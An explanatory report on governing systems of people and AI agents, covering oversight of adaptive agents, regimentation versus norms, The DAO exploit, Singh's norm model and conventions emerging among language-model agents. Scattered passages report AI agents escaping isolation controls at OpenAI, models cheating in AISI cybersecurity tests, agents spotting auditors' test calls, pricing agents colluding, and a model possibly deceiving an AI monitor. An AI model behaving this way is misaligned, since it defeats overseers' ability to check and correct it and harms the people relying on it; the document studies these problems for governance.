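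Learning can also help agents recover from their own mistakes, though perhaps too late. Pierucci and colleagues describe an agent that earned rewards by cutting down trees in a simulated landscape. While the agent was still unskilled, cutting faster always earned it more. As it became more skilful, it destroyed the whole forest and earned nothing for a long time before it learned to cut sustainably. Such a slow recovery is acceptable in a simulation, but in a clinic it would not help the patients who went untreated in the meantime.

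Overseers can use adaptive software too. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person spending one minute on each, for 2,000 hours a year, would have needed about 77 years to read them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, helped to investigate an incident involving about 12,000 agents and, according to Inc. Russia, said that there was too much data to make sense of without AI.

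Finding all four incidents is encouraging but not strong evidence that the search misses little, because a search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Claude was also reviewing transcripts of Claude models, and copies of a model can share errors. The programmer Simon Willison objects in the Inc. Russia article that a model may suspect that another model is watching and try to deceive it. He would rather rely on detailed records of network activity. The two approaches are compatible, since an AI monitor can search records that the monitored agent cannot alter.

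### When adaptation makes oversight harder

Two hypothetical clinics use adaptive booking agents. The first receives a new version every three months. Staff test it on the clinic's own cases before using it, and can return to the previous version if something goes wrong. The vendor trains the agent on complaints from patients and other clinics as well as on the bookings it makes. The clinic has time to learn how each new version behaves, and the changes are likely to correct some of the faults people have noticed.

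The second clinic's agent learns from every booking, so test results soon go out of date. It can also often tell an auditor's test call from a real one. Its only measure of success is how early its own patients are seen, which gives it an incentive to exploit that measure. It competes for appointments with forty other agents that learn in the same way, and their learning keeps changing the problem. The overseer may have no suitable response to new behaviour, and a lost appointment may do harm before anyone can restore it.

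The premise that adaptive and unpredictable agents are harder to oversee is therefore much stronger for the second clinic than for the first. The difficulty depends on how fast behaviour changes compared with how fast overseers can check it, what the agents learn from, whether they can detect checks, and whether someone can reverse the damage. The uneven safety gaps across Anthropic's models in the sepsis and news tasks suggest that an agent's capability alone does not determine the difficulty. A clinic can choose the first arrangement for its own agent but has no authority to impose it on the agents that patients and other clinics bring.

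## What technical control can and cannot prevent

A clinic can control which actions its software accepts from other people's agents, even though it cannot control how those agents learn. For example, its calendar can reject a booking for an occupied slot, no matter who sends the request or how much the agent has changed. The fifth premise of the argument for norms is that such controls prevent only some of the bad outcomes that participants produce together.

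*Regulated MAS* (multiagent systems), by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), credits Jones and Sergot with distinguishing regimentation from regulation. Regimentation makes participants unable to break a rule, while regulation leaves them able to break it but gives them reasons not to. A bank can regiment the rule against overdrawing an account, because its own software holds the balance. But it can only regulate cheque-writing, because a customer with $50 in the account can still write a cheque for $80. A prohibition in a language model's prompt is also regulation, because the model can still do what the prompt forbids.

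### How software makes violations impossible

The simplest method is to give each participant access rights. In Singh's design for the ocean observatory, the software carries out a request only if the participant's role allows it. A teacher with the role of educator, for example, can open datasets but needs the owner's agreement to use an instrument. Permission can also depend on circumstances. An owner, for instance, may withdraw an instrument from the shared pool only when nobody is using it.

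A fixed protocol also controls the order of events. It divides an activity into stages and lists the messages or time limits that move it from one stage to the next, so a buyer can bid only while an auction is open.

An electronic institution combines access rights with protocols and passes all interaction through its own software. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, describe a program that can run any such institution from a written specification of its rules. It handles a bid in four steps:

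1. The buyer's agent sends the bid to its governor, a program that belongs to the institution and handles all of that agent's messages.
2. The governor forwards the bid to another program, which manages the auction.
3. The auction's manager checks whether the protocol allows this message at this stage and whether the bid meets any further conditions.
4. If the bid passes, the auction moves on and the other participants' governors deliver the message. If it fails, it goes no further, and the governor informs the agent.

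In one run, a buyer called BIGWire tried to order 0 units at €18, and the software rejected the order because it broke a condition in the specification. The software can also record obligations: when an agent accepts an offer, its governor records that the agent owes a payment, and deletes the record once the agent has paid. But blocking a message is easier than getting an unwilling agent to send one, and recording a debt does not make the agent pay it.

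Some systems check an act after it happens and undo it if it broke a rule. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a ban on throwing a six with a die. Preventing sixes in advance requires banning all throws, whereas a system that can undo a throw needs to cancel only the sixes. This works only for reversible acts. A clinic can cancel a booking, but it cannot restore a vaccine dose that has spoiled outside the cold store.

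### What technical control does well

Software can act faster than any official, as the exchange's automatic five-second pause did in the 2010 crash.

Technical control also treats all participants alike, including agents whose internals nobody can inspect. *Fencing the Open Fields* (Noriega, 2006) describes MASFIT, a system that lets software agents bid in several Catalan fish markets at once. The markets do not check whether a buyer's agent is competent or honest. The agent decides for itself when to bid, but it cannot send messages that the rules exclude.

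When regimentation makes a violation impossible, nobody has to detect it, find the agent's principal or choose a punishment. This is a considerable advantage if Kolt is right to doubt that fines and disapproval work on AI agents as they do on people. Regimentation also protects participants from their own mistakes, which Grossi and colleagues give as a reason policy makers often favour it. But policy makers are boundedly rational too, and have to write rules for circumstances they cannot foresee. According to Grossi and colleagues, people often assume regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and efficient, although researchers have rarely studied such assumptions formally.

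A technical control can be useful even when it does not guarantee a good result. In Paliskara and colleagues' group orders, teams honoured a user's request more often when the software blocked checkout until the ordering agent had read its messages. The block could ensure that the agent received the request, but not that the agent acted on it.

### World, institution and technology

The 2015 framework by Noriega and colleagues helps show where a control fails. It describes the same system as a world of participants and things, as an institution that sets rules for how the system should work, and as the technology that implements those rules. An action takes effect only if it is valid in all three. In online chess, for example, a move counts only if a player makes it, the website receives it, and it is legal and on time.

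Software can apply every rule correctly and still produce the wrong result if the institution's records are inaccurate. For example, a record may list forty doses in a cold store where the vaccine has spoiled, or three nurses may share a login, so that all their work appears under one name. Shared logins are also an example of a wider problem that Törnberg takes from organisational sociology, in which an organisation's formal structure differs from what its members do.

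The code has to match the rule. If a clinic's rule reserves same-day appointments for urgent patients but its code gives them to whoever asks first, the software will apply the wrong rule to everyone. Uniform treatment is then a disadvantage, because no receptionist is there to notice the mistake.

Finally, the interface has to give participants what they are entitled to under the rule. eBay needs to determine which bids arrived in time, but *Regulated MAS* points out that eBay does not control the computers and networks its users rely on. A buyer who bids before the deadline may lose because of a slow connection, even if eBay's rule is fair and its code is correct. Some of the group orders failed in a similar way, because a user's request had been sent but had not reached the agent that placed the order.

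### The DAO

The best-known mismatch between code and rule occurred in 2016 at The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The fund's rules were written as a smart contract, a program that the network runs automatically, so no manager had to approve a withdrawal.

Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares the DAO fund to a cash machine that checks a customer's balance, hands over the money and only then updates the account. Suppose a member has 100 ether, Ethereum's currency. The program reads a balance of 100, pays out 100 and then sets the balance to zero. If another request arrives between the payment and the update, the recorded balance is still 100 and the program pays again. Ten payments before the update would total 1,000 ether. Updating the balance before paying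 would have prevented this, because the program would have read a balance of zero on the second request.

An attacker used this flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund, according to the AI Incident Database. Fortune values the ether at about $60 million. The money went into an offshoot of the fund, where the code prevented the attacker from withdrawing it for 27 days. The code had failed to prevent the attack, but the delay it imposed gave people time to discuss what to do.

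On 20 July 2016 the Ethereum community reversed the withdrawal through a hard fork, a change to the shared software that makes the new version incompatible with the old one. The fork moved the money to an account from which The DAO's investors could reclaim 1 ether for every 100 of their tokens, the price they had paid. According to the AI Incident Database, many Ethereum users objected that the fork violated the basic tenets of blockchain technology. Some kept running the old version, which became known as Ethereum Classic.

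If the code was the fund's only rule, the withdrawal was valid and nothing had gone wrong. People can call it a failure only if they judge the code by another rule, such as that members may take out only their own share. The US securities regulator did not treat the code as the only rule either. It warned that securities law can apply to "virtual" organisations whatever technology they use (SEC, 2017).

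### Acts outside the system

Software can block only what passes through it. *Regulated MAS* gives the example of commerce, where nobody can make it impossible for a seller to keep the money and not ship the goods. In the ocean observatory, a researcher may be forbidden to change the built-in software of a borrowed instrument, but has physical control of the instrument. Similarly, the five-second pause in 2010 stopped trading in the E-mini, but many individual shares kept falling in other markets.

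In Noriega's fish market system, no agent can break the bidding rules, but a buyer can still fail to pay. The market has to pay the seller for every lot sold, so buyers must sign a contract and arrange a line of credit or a similar guarantee before they can bid. Requiring payment in advance would bring the payment inside the system and make default impossible, but it would also tie up the buyers' money. The software still could not settle a dispute about whether the fish was fresh.

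### Rules that need judgement

Some rules use terms that software cannot easily check, such as "urgent", "reasonable" or "explicit". *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that bans explicit images and uses software to remove them. The software also removes videos that teach people to check themselves for breast cancer. Someone has to decide whether the rule was meant to exclude such videos.

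Language models can make many such decisions, and Slavkovik and colleagues mention research on using them to detect violations. However, a control that depends on a model's judgement will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a platform receives a million images a day, 1% of them break its rule, and a filter judges 99% of both permitted and forbidden images correctly. The filter blocks 9,900 of the 10,000 forbidden images, but also 9,900 of the 990,000 permitted ones. Half of the blocked images are therefore permitted, so the platform needs a way for users to appeal. If an appeal goes to another copy of the same model, that copy may repeat the mistake.

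Mexico's federal government faced this problem with Compranet, its online system for awarding public contracts. According to Noriega, the software enforced deadlines, but many stages of the procedure left room for interpretation. The government therefore also relied on penalties for misconduct and published information so that buyers and suppliers could watch one another. A central authority settled disagreements. Noriega counts both Compranet and MASFIT as electronic institutions, which suggests that designers can choose how much to regiment based on how precise the rules are.

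### Violations that are justified

Participants sometimes have good reason to break a rule. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a driverless taxi that speeds because its passenger is having a medical emergency, and a robot guide dog that disobeys an order to cross the road because a car is running a red light. A person may have similar reasons, like the researcher in Singh's account who breaks a publication rule to warn the public of a health risk. Software that made these violations impossible would also prevent the better outcome in each case.

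Designers can write exceptions into the code only for situations they foresee. The three self-driving cars at the unmarked crossroads had a complete traffic code that still left them unable to move. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that designers need a small, controlled environment to cover every situation exactly.

An alternative is to provide an override. A clinic could let any doctor open any patient's record in an emergency and have the software log who did so. This handles cases that nobody foresaw, but a curious doctor can misuse the override. Because the rule against reading records without good reason is no longer regimented, somebody has to review the log.

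Regimentation can also make a bad rule harder to notice. On the platform that bans explicit images, activists post forbidden pictures in protest and accept being banned. If the platform removed every such picture before anyone saw it, it would have less evidence that users object to the rule. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that organisations are tempted to regiment activities once they become digital, because people are easier to constrain online than in the physical world. They argue that this can infringe basic rights and make society less safe. They support this with conceptual arguments and examples, not measurements, so it remains unclear how often the harm outweighs the benefit.

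### Flaws in the control itself

A control is usually software and can have faults like any other program. The attacker at The DAO did not need to break in, because the fund's own code made the payments. Mistakes in setting up a control can be just as serious. For example, a configuration error connected Anthropic's supposedly simulated tests to the internet.

Capable agents may also find faults that the designers missed. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI got around controls meant to isolate them, as Avcioglu (2026) reports. A restriction's success against weaker agents is therefore limited evidence that it will hold against stronger ones.

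Organisations can prepare for faults as well as try to prevent them. In the fish markets, the technology supplier agrees to a level of service and to penalties if the system malfunctions. This protects the markets financially, but it relies on a contract, which is itself a set of norms.

### Would better engineering remove these limits?

Many of the problems in these examples come from poor or incomplete controls, which better engineering could improve. Better sensors could bring more of the world inside the system, better models could apply vague rules, and better code would have fewer faults. But at least one limit is logical and does not depend on the quality of the engineering.

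*Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies guards, which are controls that allow or block possible next steps based on everything that has happened so far. A guard enforces a rule perfectly if it allows every course of events that obeys the rule and no others. The paper proves that some rules have no perfect guard, even with unlimited computing power.

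A guard cannot perfectly enforce a rule that borrowers must eventually return an instrument if the rule sets no deadline. However many days a borrower has kept the instrument, returning it the next day would still obey the rule, so a perfect guard has to let the borrower keep it until then. The guard therefore never forces a return, and the borrower can break the rule by keeping the instrument forever. A guard that forced a return by day 30 would prevent this, but it would also rule out a return on day 31, which the rule allows.

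The result matters less in practice than it may seem, because most organisations can add a deadline. Alechina and colleagues also prove that perfect guards exist for safety rules, which forbid some bad event, provided that the guard can look far enough ahead. The guard may need to act well before the event. If a robotic arm takes vaccine out of the cold store when no patient can arrive in time, the vaccine hasn't spoiled yet, but waste is already unavoidable, so the guard has to stop the arm from taking it out.

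These proofs assume that the guard has a complete map of what the system can do and can block any step. Setting a deadline for returning a library book solves the logical problem, but the library still cannot stop the deadline from passing or make the borrower bring the book back. Grossi and colleagues therefore list returning books within two weeks as a norm that cannot be regimented.

Engineering is most effective against faults in code. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, with a computer checking each step of the proof. It used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Language models can now write many of these proofs. Attempting a proof can also expose bugs that someone has to fix before the proof can succeed.

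Formal proofs about software can establish what tests cannot, because they cover every case within their scope. Even under ideal conditions, 3,000 test runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%. But a proof that a program never crashes, for example, does not show that its answers are right. A further proof could show that, but only if someone first stated precisely what a right answer is.

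The DAO shows how much depends on the choice of specification. One plausible specification is that no payment may exceed the balance on record at that moment. The faulty program met it, because each repeated payment matched a balance that the program had not yet updated. A proof would therefore have succeeded and left the flaw in place. Another specification is that no member may withdraw more in total than their share. The program did not meet this one, so trying to prove that it did would have exposed the flaw before anyone lost money.

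Verification can therefore close much of the gap between code and specification, and it becomes practical for more systems as proofs get easier to produce. It cannot ensure that the specification matches what people want, which is also Großmann's objection to Guaranteed Safe AI. In the vaccination scenario, a proof could show that the scheduling system always gives priority to residents over visitors, or that it always treats them equally, but the two health services would still have to agree on which of these to prove.

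## Norms as statements of what participants owe one another

If the two health services agree that residents should come before visitors, or that everyone should wait equally long, they have adopted a norm. Each clinic then owes it to patients from both countries to schedule them by that norm, whatever software it uses. The argument's conclusion is that systems of people and agents need such norms as well as technical control. That makes sense only if people can state norms precisely, resolve conflicts between them, and expect software to act on them.

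### Goals, policies, values and habits

People often use the word "norm" loosely for several different things. These statements all concern appointments at a vaccination centre:

| Statement | Kind |
|---|---|
| John's agent is trying to get an appointment before Friday. | Goal |
| The agent accepts any slot within ten kilometres without asking John. | Private policy |
| Vaccine should not go to waste. | Value |
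| Most patients who cancel do so at least a day ahead. | Regularity |
| A patient who cannot attend must tell the centre at least a day ahead. | Norm |

John's goal and policy are private to him. Singh restricts norms to dealings between participants and leaves each participant free to decide privately how to act within them. The word "policy" can be confusing here, because Kampik and colleagues also use it for rules about who may use a device or service. A government's policy on who is eligible for vaccines, for example, is a set of norms in Singh's sense.

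Values help people choose norms but do not determine them. People who value privacy could forbid a carmaker from recording passengers, or allow recording but forbid the carmaker from sharing the recordings without consent. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* gives the example of a carmaker that listens to passengers' conversations to target advertisements. Listening may break no norm, but it conflicts with the value of privacy, and that conflict gives people a reason to change the norms.

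A regularity describes what participants usually do, while a norm states what they ought to do. If most patients start cancelling an hour before their appointments, the regularity has changed, but all of those patients are still violating the norm that requires earlier notice.

### The parts of a norm

In Singh's model, every norm has a subject, an object, a context, an antecedent and a consequent. The subject is the participant the norm is about, and the object is the participant towards whom it holds. The context is the organisation in which the norm arises and which can hear complaints about it. The antecedent is the condition that triggers the norm, and the consequent is the condition that fulfils it or, for a prohibition, breaks it.

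Singh imagines two ocean laboratories, Chesapeake and Monterey, that belong to a joint organisation that studies salinity and algae. Ryzard, a researcher at Monterey, borrows an instrument from Bejan at Chesapeake and commits to returning it within an hour of being asked. Ryzard is the subject of this commitment, Bejan is its object and the joint organisation is its context. The antecedent is that Bejan has asked for the instrument, and the consequent is that Ryzard has returned it in time.

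The norm names an object, so participants know who may complain and who may waive the norm. Bejan can release Ryzard from the commitment, but the laboratory's other staff cannot. Ryzard can delegate the return to a colleague, but if the colleague doesn't do it, Ryzard may become responsible for it again.

Singh distinguishes five types of norm:

- A *commitment* requires the subject to bring about the consequent once the antecedent holds, as in Ryzard's promise.
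- An *authorisation* permits the subject to do something, such as use an instrument between seven and nine this evening.
- A *prohibition* forbids it. An owner may forbid a borrower to change the instrument's firmware, which is its built-in software.
- A *sanction* exposes the subject to a penalty from the object, such as a poor rating for changing the firmware.
- A *power* enables the subject to change the norms between participants by declaring the change. The owner of an instrument can add it to a shared pool simply by saying so.

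A norm becomes active when someone creates it, but it comes into force only when its antecedent holds. It ends when a participant ends it or its time runs out. Whether it then counts as satisfied, violated or neither (shown by a dash) depends on its type and on whether its antecedent and consequent hold.

| Antecedent | Consequent | Commitment | Authorisation | Prohibition | Sanction | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
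| False | False | – | – | – | – | – |
| False | True | Satisfied | Violated | – | – | – |
| True | False | Violated | – | Satisfied | – | Violated |
| True | True | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied |

An authorisation is violated when someone acts when its condition does not hold, for example by using the instrument at ten o'clock. A power is violated when its subject tries to use it and fails. The table has no entry for a violated sanction, so an organisation that chooses not to punish someone breaks no norm unless it has separately committed to punishing.

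### A borrowed instrument

If Ryzard changes the instrument's firmware while he has it, he violates the prohibition, and the violation is the antecedent of the sanction. If Bejan finds out, he can give Ryzard a poor rating and complain to Chesapeake. The complaint then goes through the joint organisation to Monterey, which must deal with Ryzard or risk expulsion from the joint organisation.

Bejan asks for the instrument at two o'clock, and Ryzard returns it at 2:40. Ryzard has kept his commitment to return it on time but broken the prohibition on changing its firmware. Had he returned it at 3:15 with the firmware untouched, he would have broken the commitment and obeyed the prohibition. Knowing which norm Ryzard broke helps Bejan decide whether to lend to him again, and on what terms, more than a single judgement that he behaved well or badly would.

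A prohibition and the sanction for violating it are separate norms. Chopra and Singh discuss a nurse who may not give a patient a controlled drug without a prescription and would lose a bonus for doing so. If these were a single rule, "do not do this, or else lose your bonus", a nurse who accepted the loss would have nothing left to explain. With two norms, the nurse still has to account for the act, and the hospital can decide against a penalty if, for example, the patient was dying.

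Powers also need to be kept separate from authorisations. At the observatory, a system administrator has the power to admit a new member by creating an account, but is not authorised to do so without approval from the membership department. If the administrator creates the account without approval, it still works and the newcomer is a member, though the observatory may later revoke the account and punish the administrator. A model that treated powers and authorisations as the same would wrongly record either that nobody had joined or that the administrator had done nothing wrong.

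Another of Singh's examples concerns a ban on publishing joint results without the partners' agreement. A severe algae bloom develops below the surface of the bay, where the public cannot see it, and a researcher tells the press without asking anyone. The researcher has violated the prohibition, which still binds everyone, but the observatory excuses the researcher from the sanction because the warning protected public health.

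Research sponsors expect to receive data, and the partners handle this more predictable problem differently. They amend the prohibition so that members may share what a sponsor is due without violating it. An amendment suits cases that people can foresee and describe, while an excuse can cover an emergency that nobody foresaw. Relying on an excuse is riskier for the researcher, because nobody can be sure beforehand that it will be accepted.

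### What norms add to technical control

A norm can bind a person, a laboratory or a program's principal, even when they act outside the system. Singh therefore relies on access rights for actions inside the system and on prohibitions backed by sanctions for actions outside it.

Norms also leave participants free to choose their methods. Ryzard can return the instrument himself or send a colleague. Someone can join a group by asking for membership or by accepting an invitation, and takes on the same norms either way. A fixed protocol would have to specify one method or list them all. This freedom is useful when participants run different software, though it also allows methods that the people who wrote the norm would dislike.

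Stating norms this way also makes them more durable. Singh expected nearly all of the observatory's original technology to become obsolete within its thirty-year life. A commitment to return a borrowed instrument can still hold however many times the software that records it is replaced. The ban on changing firmware may not last as long, because it refers to a particular kind of component. A ban on altering how the instrument works would last longer but is harder to apply, since it is unclear whether recalibrating a sensor would violate it.

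This kind of vagueness is a serious objection to norms because participants cannot tell whether they are complying. Chopra and Singh want norms to be clear enough, or even objectively checkable, to prevent disputes over whether someone has broken them. Many norms can meet this standard. For example, "within an hour" is better than "promptly", and a borrower loses little by the change.

Other terms are hard to define this way. A clinic that defines an urgent case by a list of symptoms will eventually meet a patient who is in danger and has none of them. It can instead give a nurse the power to declare a case urgent. Agents then need only check whether the nurse has done so, and someone qualified makes the hard judgement. Courts work in a similar way. Legal theorists hold that judges may use discretion where the law is unclear, and that they extend the law by doing so, as *Consent as a Foundation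 for Responsible Autonomy* notes. The drawback is delay, because a nurse who can assess fifty cases a day will not keep up with agents that submit five thousand.

### When norms conflict

A participant may face norms that conflict. Suppose John's home clinic forbids his agent to send his medical record abroad, while the vaccination centre across the border requires the record before it will treat him. Both norms are reasonable, but John's agent has to break one of them or give up the appointment.

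Within a single organisation, designers can look for conflicts before anyone joins. Singh's method includes checking that no norm prohibits a participant from keeping a commitment, and that whoever is supposed to apply a sanction has the power and permission to do it. Comparing norms only two at a time can miss conflicts. The three self-driving cars at the unmarked crossroads could have met any two of their duties to give way, but not all three.

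Checking is harder when a participant belongs to several organisations, because there may be no single organisation that knows all the norms that apply. Singh considers detecting such conflicts a crucial problem for future work and suggests that agents could examine their norms before taking on a new role. This would have warned John's agent, but for John to be vaccinated, the two health services would still have had to work together to rank the two norms or add an exception.

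Even a privilege can create a conflict. In Singh's example, Yong has the power to publish a report just by emailing a website, and Zhang does not. If both are forbidden to publish, Yong can violate the ban with a careless email, but Zhang can't. An agent that accepts every power it is offered may therefore expose its principal to trouble.

Chopra and Singh hold that some conflicts between norms are the fault of the society rather than the participant. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals bread to feed his sister's starving family. Stealing is wrong, and so is letting them starve. Chopra and Singh fault the society that left him with only these choices. This reasoning does not fit every conflict, because some people knowingly take on incompatible commitments, as when a contractor promises the same week to two customers.

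Norms can conflict even when they are not explicit. The rules of the clinic and the vaccination centre would conflict even if they existed only as staff habits. Writing the rules down in a standard form gives people and software a chance to find the conflict before a patient is waiting.

### Can software follow a norm?

One might object that software cannot owe anyone anything. A program that never changes the firmware because its code lacks that function is constrained, but it is not following a norm.

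Singh's design avoids much of this difficulty because the subject of a norm is a principal, and the agent only represents that principal. Ryzard owes Bejan the instrument even if his agent handles the loan. Other participants judge compliance by what the agent does in its dealings with them, without having to work out what it believes. Similarly, a company's order system can put the company in breach of contract without understanding contracts.

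The objection still matters for what agents can be expected to do. Kampik and colleagues sort agents into three classes. Norm-unaware agents comply only if something external forces them to. Norm-aware agents can recognise a norm, decide whether to comply and adapt their behaviour. They may weigh their goals against the penalty and the chance of enforcement. Value-aware agents can also help make and revise norms by reasoning about the values that a norm supports.

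Singh's agents have a filter that checks each action they attempt and stops those that are not authorised. By default, it also stops actions that would violate a prohibition. The norm then acts as a constraint on the rest of the agent's program, but it remains a norm for the principal, who can still tell the agent to break it or act without the agent. The filter's task can be difficult because some actions create new norms, and it has to work out whether those are authorised too. For instance, an organisation should not commit Ryzard to rebooting a colleague's instrument without the colleague's permission.

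Agents built on language models can read a norm in ordinary language and act on it, though unreliably, without a filter to enforce it. This looks more like following the norm than being constrained by it. The models that cheated in AISI's cybersecurity tests often did not describe their conduct as wrong, so they may not have recognised the violation.

A model's behaviour may also depend on details irrelevant to the norm. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 12 models through five economic and social games. One model's cooperation rate fell by 58 points when the same two actions were listed in reverse order, but such extremes were uncommon. Changes to presentation alone affected behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to content, such as moral language or a selfish persona, affected it in 56 of 111. The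 models thus responded mainly to what they were told, which is a minimum requirement for following a norm. A clinic would still be wise to test its rules in several wordings.

### Conventions that form among agents

Participants can also arrive at shared ways of acting without anyone writing them down, as when speakers of a language come to use the same word for something. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which two players at a time each pick a name from a list and gain points if they pick the same one. The pairs keep changing, and nobody sees what the whole group is doing.

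In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 language-model agents play this game with ten letters. Each player gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The agents remembered their last five interactions, and their instructions did not mention a group. With all four models tested, the whole group came to use one letter. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

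Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. When Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third interaction, agents picked M 56.3% of the time. Agents that had mismatched twice leaned towards M, whichever letter they had tried first. As more agents used M, others matched on it more often, which reinforced the tendency.

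In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the agents may have been reproducing research in their training data. They described the game to 14 models, most of which identified it as a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. The three researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). When they asked models about the game, every answer assumed a single partner. Players who stuck with their first success would have left different pairs using different letters, so that strategy cannot explain agreement across the group. An agent also cannot work out which letter will win just from knowing the game.

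Bin Tareaf also tested whether agents agree because they all favour the same names on the list. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, groups using seven of the eight models still agreed but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, while groups using the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the letters for every agent at every interaction, so the order of the list cannot explain their result.

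Whether a convention comes from interaction or from training data matters little for governance, as long as the agents follow it. It matters more that each group in these experiments consisted of copies of one model. If agents agree partly because they share leanings, agents from different developers may find it harder to agree.

Who meets whom also affects whether agents settle on a shared convention. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents in networks where each dealt with only three neighbours. In networks with tight clusters, more rival conventions survived, and agents that linked different clusters matched their partners less often. A longer memory made these networks settle faster, but into a lasting split, while it made more evenly mixed networks settle more slowly.

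Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that a simple rule described the agents' choices well. An agent estimates from memory the probability *b* that its partner will choose a given letter, and picks the letter with the highest expected score:

100*b* − 50(1 − *b*) = 150*b* − 50.

If recent partners chose M three times and P twice, M has an expected score of 40 and P has an expected score of 10, so the agent picks M. Its choice depends on what it expects others to choose, and nothing in the calculation represents an obligation to them.

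Nobody chooses such a convention, and testing agents one at a time may not reveal which one a group will adopt. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the measured choice probabilities of four models to simulate groups of agents. When the options were "her" and "his", groups based on Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups based on GPT and Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical leanings. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups made more predictable choices. A small trial can therefore give a false idea of what a large system will do.

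### From convention to norm

In the naming game, a player who breaks the convention loses points, so nobody else needs to object. Norms matter most where a participant can gain by breaking them, as Ryzard might by changing the firmware. The fact that agents can agree on a letter is therefore weak evidence that they would develop a ban on altering borrowed equipment. Singh says that research on emerging norms mostly deals with simple ones, such as which side of the road to drive on.

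Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents post, offers some evidence of how agents react to conduct they dislike. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as the largest of its kind, with millions of agents. *MoltNet* (2026) examined 189 of its communities and used a language model to judge whether recurring patterns in the posts amounted to norms. The model identified at least one clear norm in 130 of the communities, though a recurring pattern may be only a habit.

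Complaints are better evidence, because they suggest that an agent expected the others to behave differently. Posts containing commands for a token-minting scheme had spread into communities devoted to other subjects, and 21 of the 30 such communities that discussed the scheme had at least one complaint about it. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) similarly found that potentially risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that upheld a norm. Barrie and Törnberg's objection is stronger here than in the naming game, because the human forums on which agents are trained contain many complaints. One complaint per community is also a low threshold, and the complaints may not have changed what the offenders did.

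Conventions can also be easy to overturn. Flint Ashery and colleagues took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used a rival one. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2%, or about one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In earlier experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. A few agents controlled by one owner might therefore be able to change how a whole system behaves, without anyone deciding that it should.

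Unlike a convention, a written norm still applies however many agents ignore it, and those agents are violating it. But Kampik and colleagues warn that norms written in advance may lose their relevance as an open system changes. Changing a written norm also affects everyone at once, including an agent halfway through a plan that was permitted when it started. With a convention, it may be unclear whether there is a rule at all. Researchers commonly say that a convention has emerged when 90% of participants follow it, but a newcomer cannot see that figure.

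Chopra and Singh allow for prescriptive norms that begin as regularities and become binding when the participants adopt them through their own procedure for making rules. Suppose booking agents have come to release unwanted appointments by noon, and this suits the clinics. Once the clinics adopt the practice as a norm, new agents can read it on arrival, and a patient who loses a slot to a late release has someone to complain to. The clinics can also decline to adopt a practice, which matters when the practice benefits the agents' owners at other people's expense, as high prices did in the simulated markets.

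## Enforcement by detection and sanction

A patient who complains that an agent released an appointment too late gains little unless the complaint has some consequence. A norm that participants can profit from breaking may do little good without enforcement.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a participant gains g by violating a norm and has a probability p of suffering a sanction that costs S. The violation then costs pS on average, so it does not pay if

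pS > g.

The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its standard form in 1968. If an agent gains 100 from a violation and the probability of being sanctioned is 0.2, the sanction must exceed 100/0.2 = 500 to deter it. If agents then learn which violations go unnoticed and the probability falls to 0.05, the sanction must exceed 2,000. A sanction of 600 would have been enough before, but the average penalty per violation is now only 30. Enforcement can therefore stop working when agents adapt, even if the norm and the sanction stay the same.

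The term p is the probability that overseers notice a violation, trace it to the right party and apply the sanction. If they notice half of all violations, trace half of those and punish 80% of the ones they trace, p is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If they can't trace any, p is zero no matter how many they notice.

Raising the sanction S cannot always substitute for raising the probability of detection p, because violators can lose only what they have. Suppose an operator would gain 100 from a violation and can abandon an agent's identity, with its good ratings, and start again under a new name. If the old identity is worth 300, a sanction above 300 deters no more than a sanction of 300, so p must exceed 100/300, or one third, to deter the violation. With p at 0.05, the operator risks an average loss of 15 for a gain of 100.

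A sanction that grows with the harm can also limit how much harm violators do. A fixed fine may persuade the two kettle shops not to collude, but if they collude anyway, it gives them no reason to charge $35 instead of $40. Damages in proportion to the overcharge would give them one, because they would owe less at $35. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) draws on a model of price-fixing by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which fixed fines alone leave the long-run cartel price unchanged, whereas larger damages or a higher chance of detection lower it.

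### False alarms

Detectors also flag participants who have done nothing wrong. If 1% of 10,000 acts violate a norm, a detector that catches 95% of the violations but wrongly flags 5% of the permitted acts will flag 95 violations and 495 permitted acts.

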